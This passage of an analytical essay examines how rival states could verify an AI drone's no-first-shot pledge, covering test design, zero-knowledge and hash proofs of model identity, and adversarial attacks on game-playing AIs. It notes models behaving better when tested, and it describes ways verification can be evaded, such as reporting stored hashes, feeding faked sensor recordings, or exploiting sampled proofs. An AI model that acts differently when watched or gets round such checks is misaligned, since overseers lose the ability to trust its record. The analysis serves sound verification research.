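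Fresh cases keep A from preparing for particular tests, but the guarantee still covers only the kinds of situation B draws from. B can't sample from a crisis that hasn't happened, so it has to list the crises it considers plausible and sample from those. The result therefore depends on how well the list covers the crises that could occur.

The system may also behave differently because it is in a test. Some language models do this when they detect a test, and a model that behaves better in tests than in use will have a misleadingly clean record. Monitoring the model in use could reveal the difference, but some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, according to the British AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A drone's network can have a misleading record even if it can't detect tests, because simulated images differ from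 real ones in small ways and its responses may depend on those differences, by accident or by A's design.

### Who chooses the tests and who runs them

The easiest arrangement for A is to choose the tests, run them and send B the log, but A then controls what B sees. Suppose A's drones fire without provocation in one encounter out of 100. After 1,000 encounters, A has about ten failures. If it deletes them, the remaining 990 clean results give an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.3 percent, less than a third of the true rate. Even an honest A may leave out failures that it blames on a software fault it has since repaired.

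Such a log can still be useful. Failures that A reports are believable, because A had a reason to hide them. A could make the rest of the log more believable by publishing its list of tests before running them and accounting for every one afterwards. A false log would also embarrass A if it were later exposed. But even a believable log would leave out situations that A didn't think of.

B is better placed to supply those, since it knows how its own captains behave. If B chooses the tests and A runs them, B can include the minute-long radar lock, the warning shot at 300 metres and whatever else worries it, while A keeps its weights private. This arrangement best suits the remedy of Luck and colleagues, provided that A freezes the network before it sees B's list.

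B then needs evidence that A ran the fixed weights, used the configuration it uses at sea and reported the results truthfully. The configuration is easy to overlook. If A ran the tests at a low sampling temperature and patrolled at a higher one, every entry in the log could be accurate and still mislead B. The proof in the third step should therefore cover the temperature and the rest of the software that affects the action, or B's inspectors should be present during the tests.

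B would also want the scores behind each action, because a log that records only "held fire" doesn't show whether the score for firing was far below the top score or just under it. A may be reluctant to reveal the scores, since they would show B how close each manoeuvre came to drawing a shot. A also learns from B's list of tests which incidents B expects and perhaps how B's ships would act in them. B could hide the important cases among many ordinary ones, but A would then have to run many more tests.

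B learns most if it runs the tests itself, at home with a copy of the weights or on a guarded computer that A supplies, because it can then choose each test based on earlier results. Suppose a silent flash raises the fire score without causing a shot. In a fixed list of tests, that near miss would count as a success. B's engineers can instead make the flash brighter, move the ship closer and try again. If they have the weights, they can also calculate which small changes to the inputs would raise the fire score fastest, and use that to search for a violation.

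Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check for themselves against objective standards. Tests that B runs itself are somewhat similar, because any engineer with the same weights, configuration, input and random draw can repeat them. But the tests show only how the network responds to the inputs B tries.

B should keep its search for the worst case separate from its estimate of the failure rate. The search deliberately picks unusual situations, so a violation it finds doesn't show how often the drones would fire at sea, and the rule of three doesn't apply if it finds none. To estimate the failure rate, B needs cases drawn at random, including routine ones. It could run the random cases first, before anyone adjusts the weights or anything else, and then search for the worst case.

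All three arrangements require someone to supply a simulator. If B uses A's, it adopts A's assumptions about how hostile frigates behave. If B builds its own, the simulator may misrepresent the drone's camera, and A can dismiss any violation as an artefact. The two states could share the work, with A modelling the drone and its sensors and B modelling the behaviour of its ships. They could then check the simulator against a few staged encounters at sea, with the guns unloaded. These would be too few to estimate the failure rate precisely, but they could show whether the network's scores in the simulator match its scores in front of a real ship.

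If the language model that advises A's commanders is on public sale, B can test it on thousands of scenarios, as Jensen and colleagues did with eight models, without asking A for anything. But the version on A's classified network has its own instructions, documents and tools, and perhaps further training. Jensen and colleagues warn that such a system may behave differently from the models they tested and needs its own rigorous evaluation. B would need A's permission to evaluate that version.

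## What does a rival learn from proof that the weights are identical?

B can learn about one particular file of weights from a test log, a search or a completed proof, but A could put a different file on its drones. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, describe a similar deception by companies called "fairwashing", in which a provider gives its users a biased model but shows auditors an unbiased one. An identity proof should stop A from showing B one file and deploying another.

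### From a fingerprint to a proof

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length. SHA-256, one of the most common, produces 256 bits, and about half of them flip if A changes a single weight in its eighth decimal place. The fastest known way to find two files with the same hash is to try about 2^128, or 3 × 10^38, files. If B has a copy of A's weights, it can therefore check whether the file on a drone is identical by comparing the two files' hashes.

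If A wants to keep the weights secret, it can publish a cryptographic commitment. In the simplest kind, A attaches a long random number to the file and publishes the hash of the two together. The random number stops B from testing guesses, for instance by hashing a public model that it suspects A of using. A cannot later produce a different file that matches the published hash.

Neither the hash nor the commitment shows which weights a drone is running. A drone asked to report its hash could return a stored copy of the expected one while running different weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes secure hardware that would hash the weights and the surrounding code during testing and again in deployment, so that inspectors could compare the hashes. The paper estimated that this technique was one to four years from being ready and left open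 whether existing AI chips are secure enough for it.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that the weights produced the action. A's computer records every intermediate number in the calculation, and A commits to the list. B can't check billions of steps, and a few spot checks would probably miss a single false number, so A first has to turn the list into a curve. For example, the list 3, 5 lies on the line 3 + 2x, with x = 0 for the first number and x = 1 for the second. The false list 3, 6 lies on 3 + 3x. Comparing the two lists at one random place misses the difference half the time. But the lines agree only at x = 0, so comparing them at a random whole number from 0 to 999 misses it only once in 1,000 times.

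Real proofs use far longer lists and far more points. The system described in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) draws its random numbers from about 2 × 10^37 possibilities. The same idea works for equations such as "this number is the product of those two", which lets B check that each step follows from the ones before. A can also mix random numbers into the curves so that B learns nothing about the weights from the points it sees. Solberg's system omits this step, so it is suitable only for models whose weights are already public.

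Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, states the resulting guarantee formally. Let c be the published commitment, x the input and y the output. The verifier learns only that

some set of weights W that matches c gives f(W, x) = y

NanoZK proves each layer of the network separately and links the proofs, so that each layer's output must be the next layer's input. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a false proof for a 32-layer network would be accepted with a probability of at most about 3 × 10^−37. Wang leaves out of scope how the network was trained and attacks that use inputs designed to fool it. If sunlight on a wheelhouse window makes one of A's drones fire, A can prove that the network produced that decision as easily as it can for any other.

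Wang measured complete proofs only for small parts of a network, but Solberg can prove that a model with 32 billion parameters processed 4,096 tokens. The proof takes 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, 41 to 50 times as long as the processing itself. FlashProve, the system in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), handles 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives its overhead as 70 to 95 times.

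### What the proof is worth to B

Suppose B wants to know how likely A's drones are to break the pledge in the next crisis. Let s be the probability that A fields something other than the disclosed model. Let v be the chance that such a substitute would break the pledge, and w the same chance for the disclosed model. Before any identity proof, B's estimate is

s × v + (1 − s) × w

A proof that covers every drone reduces s to zero and leaves w. It therefore lowers B's estimate by

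s × v + (1 − s) × w − w = s(v − w)

If s is 0.3, v is 0.5 and w is 0.05, the proof lowers B's estimate from 18.5 percent to 5 percent. But if B knows nothing reassuring about the disclosed model and puts w at 0.5 as well, the proof leaves the estimate at 50 percent.

| | No identity proof | Identity proof |
|---|---|---|
| B has not tested the disclosed model (w = 0.5) | 50% | 50% |
| B has tested it thoroughly (w = 0.05) | 18.5% | 5% |

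Most of the improvement in this example comes from the tests, which lower the estimate by 31.5 percentage points without any proof. The proof lowers it by another 13.5 points, but only if B has done the tests, because the proof only lets B apply what it knows about the file to the drones at sea. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates checking that a declared model produced certain outputs from checking that the model has the required properties.

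With the proof, B also applies its mistakes about the disclosed network to the deployed one, such as a figure of 5 percent that rests on a test set A knew in advance. The proof can also raise B's estimate. If B's engineers have found that the disclosed network fires after three seconds of radar lock, B may put w at 0.8 and hope that A has secretly replaced the network. Proof that A has not replaced it raises B's estimate from 71 percent to 80 percent.

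B also learns something if A refuses to give a proof. Suppose an honest A would agree nine times out of ten and a cheating A never would. After a refusal, the probability of a substitute rises from 30 percent to 81 percent, and B's estimate of a breach rises from 18.5 percent to 41 percent. But if an honest A would refuse half the time because of the cost or the risk to its secrets, B's estimate of a breach rises only to 26 percent. A refusal therefore becomes stronger evidence of cheating as proofs get cheaper and expose fewer secrets.

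The calculation assumes that the proof covers every drone. If inspectors instead hash the files on five of A's twenty drones, chosen at random, and A has changed the weights on two, the chance that they miss both is

15/20 × 14/19 ≈ 55 percent

A check in harbour also covers only that moment, unless the inspectors seal the computer or A proves the drone's decisions in flight.

### What the proof leaves open

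B's captain cares about what happens at sea, but the proof covers only the calculation that turns a list of readings into a score or an action. A could record the sensors on a quiet afternoon, feed the recording to the disclosed network ten times a second, and prove every "hold course" while other weights flew the drone. Similarly, a proof about an answer from A's language-model adviser doesn't show that the intelligence reports in its prompt were true. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) explicitly excludes the truth of what a model receives from outside tools.

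B could make it harder for A to pass off faked readings. B's ship could flash a random pattern of light at the drone, and A would have to commit to each camera image within a second of taking it. A would later have to show B the images that contain the flashes and prove that the disclosed network had processed them.

The proof covers only the parts of the configuration that the two states write into the statement being proved. Solberg's statement includes the weights, the temperature, the full prompt, the output, the rule for when the output ends, and a random number supplied by the client. The client's number determines the random draws, so the operator can't rerun the model until it gives a convenient answer. If the operator puts hidden instructions before the prompt, it can only prove a different statement, which the client rejects. Without the rule for when the output ends, any shortened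 answer would pass as genuine, so advice to "strike the battery, but only if it fires first" could reach a commander as "strike the battery".

For the drones, the statement would also have to name the numerical precision, the software that turns scores into an action, and any check that can block the gun from firing. Anything that A and B forget to list can change without affecting the proof.

Even a complete statement doesn't show that anyone acted on the output. Song's guarantee is that the provider holds a record of a correct calculation, whichever machine produced it. This is enough for a customer of a language model, who receives the output with the proof. B would also receive the proof, but the gun's signal might have come from somewhere else. B can partly check this by watching the drones. If its sailors see one fire at 14:03, A has to produce a proof in which the disclosed network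 chose to fire at 14:03, or admit that something else fired the gun. This check is possible only after the shot, and B can't check every turn and approach in the same way.

A could also claim that it has no proof for the minute in question because a computer failed, so the agreement should specify in advance what happens if a proof is missing. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, and that a treaty on AI could treat the refusal itself as a breach.

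The identity proof doesn't cover A's other weapons. A could keep a second type of drone that it never declared, or an officer could fire a missile from the shore. Suppose B puts the chance of a first shot from something undeclared at 10 percent, independent of the declared drones. The proof then lowers B's overall estimate of the chance of a first shot from 27 percent to 14.5 percent, instead of from 18.5 percent to 5 percent. Baker and colleagues suggest ways to find undeclared AI projects, but these are meant to detect thousands of chips running for months. A drone's network may need only one small chip, so A could hide it far more easily.

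According to Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, the early system for verifying that states weren't building nuclear weapons focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a weapon despite the inspections, which led governments to strengthen the system greatly. The stronger version lets inspectors investigate suspicious sites much more easily and has had no known major failure.

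### The same file and the same behaviour

A hash is a stricter test than B needs. Suppose A rounds every weight to the nearest thousandth to save memory. The hash changes completely, although the drone may still choose the same action in almost every situation. If A only reorders the units in a layer, the hash also changes, but the drone behaves exactly as before. B can't ignore small changes, though, because altering two of 1,218 numbers was enough to plant a fault in Crayton's game-playing networks. The hash changes in all three cases, so B needs other evidence to tell the harmless changes from the dangerous one.

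Rounding is a practical problem for most proof systems because a chip's rounding can vary from run to run, and a proof requires one exact answer. Solberg therefore converts each model into a version that uses only whole numbers. For the model with 32 billion parameters, the converted version and the original agree on the most likely next token at 86.3 percent of positions in a standard text. The converted versions of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard benchmarks, so a good average score may hide many individual changes. If A wants to use such proofs, it should convert its network before testing it and put the converted version on the drones, because a test record for the original would not apply to the converted version.

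Song tries to avoid the conversion by proving the model as it actually runs, with an allowance for rounding errors. To save time, the proof covers a random sample of the work. At the default settings, a provider could get just under half of the calculation wrong, or replace just under half of the output, and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch providers that secretly use a cheaper model, which would affect most of the work. But B worries about one shot among the 3,000 choices a drone makes in five minutes. Lowering the limit from a half to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and could still let a provider replace about 300 of those choices.

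Anchuri and colleagues propose a check that takes the operator milliseconds instead of minutes. The operator commits to the value of every unit during a calculation. The verifier then picks a random unit in the last layer and follows a random path back to the input, checking at each step that the value follows from the correct weights. In tests on an image classifier and a language model with seven billion weights, the check always caught substitutes that behaved very differently. The basic guarantee covers only such substitutes. If A retrained its network to behave differently only after a frigate had held a radar lock for a minute, the substitute might well pass the check in every ordinary encounter.

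A looser test therefore spares A some trouble over harmless changes, but it also accepts the kind of change B fears most. When the pledge concerns a single act, B has good reason to insist on an exact match, at least for the part of the system that controls the gun.

Because the proof covers only an exact match, every update to the weights creates a problem. The old proofs remain true of past flights, but the new weights have a new hash, and B has tested only the old ones. Suppose tests had lowered B's estimate for the old network to 5 percent, and B would give an untested successor 30 percent. On the day of the update, B's estimate rises to 30 percent, even if A proves that every drone carries the new file.

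Updates are frequent, as the X-62A's flight software and Maven's language models show. If A updated its drones every 30 days and B needed 21 days to test each version, the drones would run weights that B had tested for only nine days out of 30. A could delay each update until B had finished testing it, but its drones would meanwhile fly with faults A already knew how to fix. A separate guard between the network and the gun would ease the problem, because A could retrain the network while leaving the guard's file unchanged for years.

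### When both states field the same weights

A and B might also prove to each other that they use the same weights, for instance because both have bought the same language model to advise their commanders. Each would then hold a complete copy of the other's model. A could test B's model in as many invented crises as it liked, without asking B for anything.

A may learn much less from what it already knows about its own copy. The two copies compute the same function but receive different inputs. For example, A's copy is told that it advises A and that a frigate is approaching, while B's copy is told that it advises B and that a drone is circling its ship. Jensen and colleagues found that the state a model advises can greatly change how often it recommends nuclear options. If A has tested its copy as an adviser to A in 10,000 crises without a bad answer, it has a good record for that role but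 no tests of the model as an adviser to B.

A should therefore run its copy as B would. That requires the instructions, documents and tools that B gives its own copy, which B will probably keep secret. A could still write 100 sets of instructions that B might use and simulate the same crisis with each. If the model recommends restraint under all of them, A has fairly good evidence that B's copy would too, although B's real instructions may be unlike any of the 100. If it recommends a first strike under 30 of them, A learns little from the matching weights about what B's copy will do, and would do better to ask B for proof of the instructions.

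Suppose A and B also agree on the instructions, and the encounter looks the same from both sides. If the software always picks the highest-scoring option, the two copies must make the same choice. This rules out an ambush, in which one side shoots while the other holds fire, but both could still shoot. Two copies of GPT 5.4 mini, which defected at every level of similarity, would both defect. The program that cooperates with an identical text avoids mutual defection only because its author wrote it to cooperate.

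If the software draws actions at random, even the ambush is possible again. When each copy holds fire with a probability of 90 percent and the draws are independent, the chance that exactly one of them shoots is

2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 percent

Advisers with identical weights also make the same mistakes, as they do within a single patrol. Both may misread a radar picture as an incoming missile in the same hour, and each government will see the other's forces preparing to fire. But A's engineers can discover such a fault in their own copy and warn B, which both states would have reason to want.

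### Matching warheads

Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem for warheads. Suppose two states agree to dismantle 100 warheads each. Inspectors need to know that the objects going into the workshop are warheads, but the owner can't let them see the design. One solution is for the inspectors to measure the radiation from a reference warhead and use the measurement as a template, with equipment that keeps it hidden from them. They then compare every other object with the template, and the equipment shows only whether the two match.

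Physicists have designed a zero-knowledge version, in which inspectors can confirm that an object matches the reference without learning what is inside. The owner loads a set of detectors with secret starting counts, chosen so that neutrons passing through a genuine warhead will bring every detector to the same total. If the object matches, the inspectors see only that uniform total. The owner has to prepare several sets of detectors, and the inspectors decide at random which set goes with which object, so that the owner can't adjust the starting counts to suit a fake.

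A match shows that two objects are alike. If the reference was a dummy, the owner could dismantle 100 matching dummies and keep all its weapons. Inspectors couldn't tell this from the match, just as they can't tell from a hash whether a network is peaceful. They need separate evidence that the reference is real. They might take the reference without warning from a missile on alert, since a state is unlikely to rely on dummies for its defence.

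B could choose its reference in the same way, by picking one of A's drones at random as it returns from patrol and copying or committing to the weights on board. This would be good evidence that A uses those weights at sea and didn't prepare them for the inspectors. A warhead taken from a missile on alert is probably real because its owner needs it to work. A needs its drones to work too, but that doesn't rule out a network that shoots first, which might suit A's admirals. B would still have to test the weights.

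## What does each kind of disclosure give away?

B has to learn a lot about A's drones to judge whether they will comply with the pledge, and much of that information would also help B shoot them down. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this trade-off between transparency and security is the main obstacle to agreements that limit weapons.

In their model, two states would both be better off if one agreed not to arm and let the other check. The checks must reveal enough to make cheating risky. But if they reveal too much, the inspecting state will gain more by using the information to attack or to build up its own forces than by keeping the agreement.

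Suppose B will rely on A's pledge only if it has at least a 60 percent chance of detecting a fault or fraud in the drones' software, and would be tempted to attack if its chance of winning a fight rose above 60 percent. Seeing only the software that controls the gun might give B a 70 percent chance of detection and a 52 percent chance of winning, which suits both states. Seeing the whole network might raise those chances to 90 and 75 percent, so B would rely on the pledge but also be tempted to attack. If the gun software gave B only a 50 percent chance of detection, neither disclosure would work.

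Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman explain that the palaces the inspectors wanted to search were also where Saddam Hussein lived, and that the office hiding the programmes also guarded him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. If A refuses an inspection, B should therefore consider that A may be protecting other secrets rather than hiding a violation.

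Britain resisted inspections between the world wars because they would have shown how few military supplies it had, which a minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". The government feared that France would stop trusting the British guarantee it relied on against Germany. The great powers did limit large warships, which took years to build and were so hard to hide that spies could check compliance.

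A's pledge differs from these cases because it concerns the use of weapons, not their possession. B can notice a first shot without inspectors, but it needs to know beforehand whether one is likely. A would be giving up secrets to provide that forecast.

How much A gives up depends partly on what B already knows. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a disclosure gives away nothing if spying has already revealed everything in it. If B had pulled one of A's drones out of the sea and copied the weights from its memory, A would lose little by handing them over.

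### Weights

If state A hands over the weights, state B gets the capability itself. A may have spent years on simulated patrols to produce the weights, but B can copy the file in seconds and install it on its own drones. B could also retrain the network to shoot first, probably at a small fraction of the original cost. A cannot take the file back, and B might sell it or lose it to hackers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) finds that no current method gives reliable assurance about a model that anyone can alter and pass on.

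The weights also help B find mistakes to exploit, since searching for violations of the pledge shows B how to fool the drones in battle. According to *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026), attacks that use a language model's weights can outperform those that don't, and they sometimes also work on other models, even unrelated ones. A trick that B discovers on A's patrol drones might therefore work on an aircraft that A has never disclosed.

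B may not need the weights if it can run the network as often as it likes. The best-known demonstration is in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), which describes an attacker trained only to beat KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict its replies while planning. It had no access to the weights, but it won 97 percent of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength.

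The attacker plays Go so badly that amateurs can beat it. It wins by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late. One of the researchers learned to do this without a computer and beat several other superhuman programs.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developers had added practice games that started from known traps. The researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and the defender trained against it, and built a Go program with a different kind of network. They then trained new attackers against each defence. The table shows how often the new attackers won and how many positions the defender examined before each move. KataGo needs to examine only about 64 positions per move to play at a superhuman level.

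| Defence | Positions examined | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on known traps (December 2023 version) | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on known traps (December 2023 version) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on known traps (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different kind of network | 65,536 | 78% |

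The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board* reports that the attacker in the second row, which won 65 percent of its games, won only 27 percent when the defender examined 65,536 positions. Defenders also learned to beat any attack they had trained against. But training the attacker that won 81 percent took less than 5 percent of the computing power used to train the defender. Even if A fixed every weakness it knew about, B could find others and keep them secret until a war.

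More recent studies have found similar weaknesses in other games. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports training a separate opponent against each of several fixed policies for a two-player game. These opponents won more than half their games against every policy, and about 94 percent against policies from league training, in which a policy practises against many different opponents. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) describes an attacker that blocks some of its victim's actions, as B might by jamming a drone's radio. Policies trained by playing against themselves in poker and other games did badly under this attack, and longer training didn't help.

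*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports that a policy for a cooperative cooking game scored 240 points with a copy of itself but 4.6 with a partner trained to find its weakness. The policy had learned to rely on the two players moving around each other clockwise. By contrast, *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports that a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker became harder to exploit as it trained. Tseng and colleagues also think that training methods designed to approach an equilibrium, which have worked in poker and Stratego, might produce a more robust Go program.

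### When a policy can be published safely

In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, a player could publish a policy that reached such an equilibrium without losing anything by it. In matching pennies, A and B each show one side of a coin. B wins a point from A if the sides match, and A wins a point from B if they differ. If A shows heads 60 percent of the time and B knows this, B can always show heads. B then wins 60 percent of the rounds and loses 40 percent, so A loses 0.2 points a round on average. If A shows heads exactly half the time, B can't gain anything from knowing it.

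Game theorists measure this kind of weakness as exploitability. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the average, over all players, of

best payoff from switching strategy − current payoff

It is zero only at a Nash equilibrium.

The best mix can be uneven. Suppose A has one drone to watch two channels. A smuggler from B gains 3 points by getting through the northern channel unseen and 1 point by getting through the southern one, and A loses whatever the smuggler gains. If A watches the north with probability p, the smuggler expects 3(1 − p) points in the north and p in the south. These are equal when p is 75 percent, and the smuggler then averages 0.75 points whichever channel it chooses, so A can publish that percentage without helping the smuggler. If A watched each channel half the time and B found out, the smuggler would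 go north and average 1.5 points.

A must still keep the random draws secret, since a smuggler who knows where the drone will be today can take the other channel. In the identity proofs described earlier, the client can supply the number that determines the draws. If B did this and also had the weights, it could predict the drone's choices. A could instead commit to a secret number before B sends one, and have the drone combine the two. Then A couldn't pick a convenient draw, and B couldn't predict the draw but could check it afterwards.

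A's drones are unlikely to have a perfect policy, and their encounters with B's ships aren't zero-sum, because both states would lose from an accidental battle. Being predictable can then be an advantage. Suppose one of B's captains would gain 1 point by shooting at a drone that doesn't shoot back, and lose 4 points if it does. If the captain expects return fire with probability q, the average gain is

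(1 − q) − 4q = 1 − 5q

Shooting is therefore worthwhile only if q is below 20 percent. If the drones return fire 90 percent of the time but the captain believes the figure is 10 percent, A's secrecy has encouraged the attack. A gains by publishing that its drones will shoot back, but publishing which way they turn when they do would still be unwise.

### Specifications

B can learn from a published specification how far it can go without a response. If a drone may fire only when a projectile has hit it or passed within 100 metres, B's gunners could repeatedly land shells 110 metres from a drone and it would not be allowed to fire back. If the drones must also stay 500 metres from B's vessels, B could close a ten-kilometre strait to them without firing, by spacing ten boats a kilometre apart.

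If B knows where it is safe, it also knows where it can provoke the drones without drawing fire. A could make the boundary uncertain by announcing that a shell landing between 100 and 300 metres away will draw fire one time in 20. Gunners who fired 20 such shells would then face a 64 percent chance of a reply. But a captain who fired a single warning shot would face a 5 percent chance of starting a battle, the kind of accident the pledge should prevent.

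Keeping the threshold secret may not protect A for long. B could find it by dropping its shells ten metres closer at each encounter until a drone fired, which would mean one fight. A also chose the threshold, so it has already decided to accept whatever happens just short of it.

Other parts of the specification, such as how much fuel a drone keeps in reserve or when it gives up a chase, would help B mainly in a fight. A could publish only the clauses about firing, but B couldn't check whether they conflict with the unpublished ones, such as an order to protect an escorted tanker regardless of the consequences.

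### Test records and identity proofs

Coe and Vaynman warn that even voluntary reports can reveal more than the reporting state intended. Suppose 4,000 of A's 10,000 test encounters involve radio jamming and only 50 involve fog. B might conclude that jamming worries A and that A knows little about how its drones behave in fog. Any failures in the record would be even more useful to B. If the drones misjudged distances whenever the sun was low, B would know what time of day to attack.

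Records of past behaviour can be enough to exploit a player. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) presents a poker program that uses an opponent's earlier hands to find weaknesses and win more from that opponent, while remaining competitive against equilibrium strategies. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, reports that states worry about how much detail to share about the testing of military AI, and that openness could show an attacker how to interfere with a system or poison its data.

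A could hide its concerns by running the same number of tests in every category. With 20 categories and 4,000 tests in each, it would need 80,000 runs instead of 10,000, which is feasible in a simulator. Alternatively, it could publish only totals, but B would then struggle to judge whether the tests covered the encounters it fears.

Identity proofs reveal less, but they still have this problem. If A publishes a new hash every time it retrains its drones, B learns when the retraining happens. Two new hashes in the week after a naval exercise would suggest that the exercise exposed a fault. Inspectors who check the files on five drones also learn where those drones are, and Harack and colleagues note that militaries are reluctant to reveal the locations of important equipment. Daley (2026) adds in *Proving the Negative* that a rival can store such data and analyse it later with better AI.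 A state can therefore become less willing to accept monitoring as monitoring technology improves.

### Disclosing only part of the procedure

Daley calls for "filterability", which means that monitoring should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and that the inspected state should be able to check what the inspectors collected. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles came close to this. American inspectors stood outside a Soviet missile factory with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type but revealed no technical details of the permitted ones. According to Coe and Vaynman, an earlier American proposal for inspections anywhere at any time had failed, and the United States eventually decided it couldn't accept such inspections itself.

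A zero-knowledge proof could do something similar for A's weights, for example by showing that the network passed B's tests. But to show in zero knowledge that a drone never fires first, A must already have a proof that it never does, and no one can yet produce one for a network that takes in camera images. A could more realistically prove this about a small guard on the gun.

Yes-or-no answers reveal something if B can ask enough questions. B might ask whether the drone ever fires at a ship 400 metres away, then 300, then 350. Twenty yes-or-no answers can single out one possibility in a million. The two states should agree on the questions in advance. Daley also recommends testing how much a monitoring system leaks under repeated questions.

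Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, suggests opening only part of the machine to inspectors. They would examine a "verification zone", such as the software that releases a weapon, and trace where its instructions come from. The rest would stay closed, and inspectors would assume that it might contain AI. Mittelsteadt designed this to check that a human decides when to use force, but it would also suit a guard that blocks the gun until a detector registers a shot. A would still lose some security, because B would learn how the detector works and might find a way to blind it.

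#### Letting someone else run the tests

A could give its weights to a third party, which would run B's tests and report only the result. This would hide the weights from B and B's list of feared incidents from A. Coe and Vaynman caution that both states must trust the third party to report honestly and to keep out spies, whom the inspectors in Iraq failed to keep out. Rivals have seldom relied on a third party. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* covers 31 agreements. The bilateral treaties among them had 61 verification arrangements, and the two states inspected each other under 58 of these.

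States might find a computer easier to trust than an institution. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both states have inspected and can use to run calculations on secret inputs from each. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from June 2026, describes a similar auditing system that controls what information leaves it and doesn't require chips that both sides trust. The system would first verify calculations by repeating them and comparing the results, then switch to zero-knowledge proofs once they are practical.

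Such a system could also limit how many tests B runs. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that one version of the Go attacker needed 545 million training steps. With 10,000 runs, B could put a useful upper bound on the drones' failure rate but would have far too few to train an attacker that way. B could still train an attacker against a similar network of its own and hope that the attack carries over. In the experiments by Tseng and colleagues, the original Go attacker won 2.5 percent of its games against the new kind of network, which it had never trained against.

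#### Revealing only if the other side does

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, consider two countries in a dispute over territory. The first doesn't know how strong the second is, and offers it too little. The second could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also learn which of two places is its weak point.

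Suppose the first country would gain 2 points from a surprise attack on the right place and lose 3 from an attack on the wrong one. Without an inspection, it has an even chance of guessing right and would lose half a point on average, so it doesn't attack. An inspection would reveal the right place, and an attack would then gain it 2 points for certain. The second country therefore refuses to be inspected, and if it is strong, the two go to war over the poor offer.

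DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this with a program game in which the programs also determine what each country reveals. Each country's program discloses that country's secrets only if the other's program is committed to doing the same and keeping to the agreed terms, which can include leaving the weak point alone. A country that submits any other program learns nothing and faces punishment. DiGiovanni and Clifton's result is much like Tennenholtz's, but it covers games in which the players have secrets.

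They present the result as an upper limit on cooperation and acknowledge that current systems lack the necessary abilities. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing source code may be impractical. States face a further difficulty, because B's admirals would still be free to exploit A's weak point even if B's program could not.

A and B could approximate the idea by disclosing in small steps. A might open the guard on one type of drone, then go further only after B had done the same for its ships' automated defences. If B stopped cooperating, A would have lost one step's worth of secrets. The missile treaty was similarly reciprocal. According to *If you can't trust then verify*, American inspectors spent two decades outside the Russian factory while Russian inspectors watched an American one in Utah.

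### Would states agree to any of this?

The American think tank NIPP (2026) mocks the idea that hostile states would limit capabilities they consider critical, and complains that Washington tends to overlook violations to keep agreements alive. Marijan expects military AI to remain highly classified and outside evaluation to be difficult, but thinks states could still offer "translucency", a partial view of the systems that matter most for global stability.

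Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about AI agreements in general, and think states could verify rules for computing in data centres after a few years of serious work. But they rate the prospects for verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of effort. A drone is mobile and secret, and any detailed check of its behaviour involves examining how it fights.

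These judgements are closer than they seem, because the sceptics have a strong case against disclosing a whole fighting system and the more hopeful proposals would disclose as little of it as possible. NIPP's objection is also weaker against A's pledge than against a ban, since A would keep its drones and promise only not to fire first. Political conditions may matter as much as the technology. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman's 2026 book argues that the uncertainty created by a change of leader or by social unrest can make arms control possible.

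If A and B reach an agreement, it may cover only what they can check without revealing much. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley recounts that they settled on a treaty that left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections. A and B might similarly agree on a pledge about the gun but leave out how closely the drones may approach a ship, because checking that would require inspecting the software that flies them.
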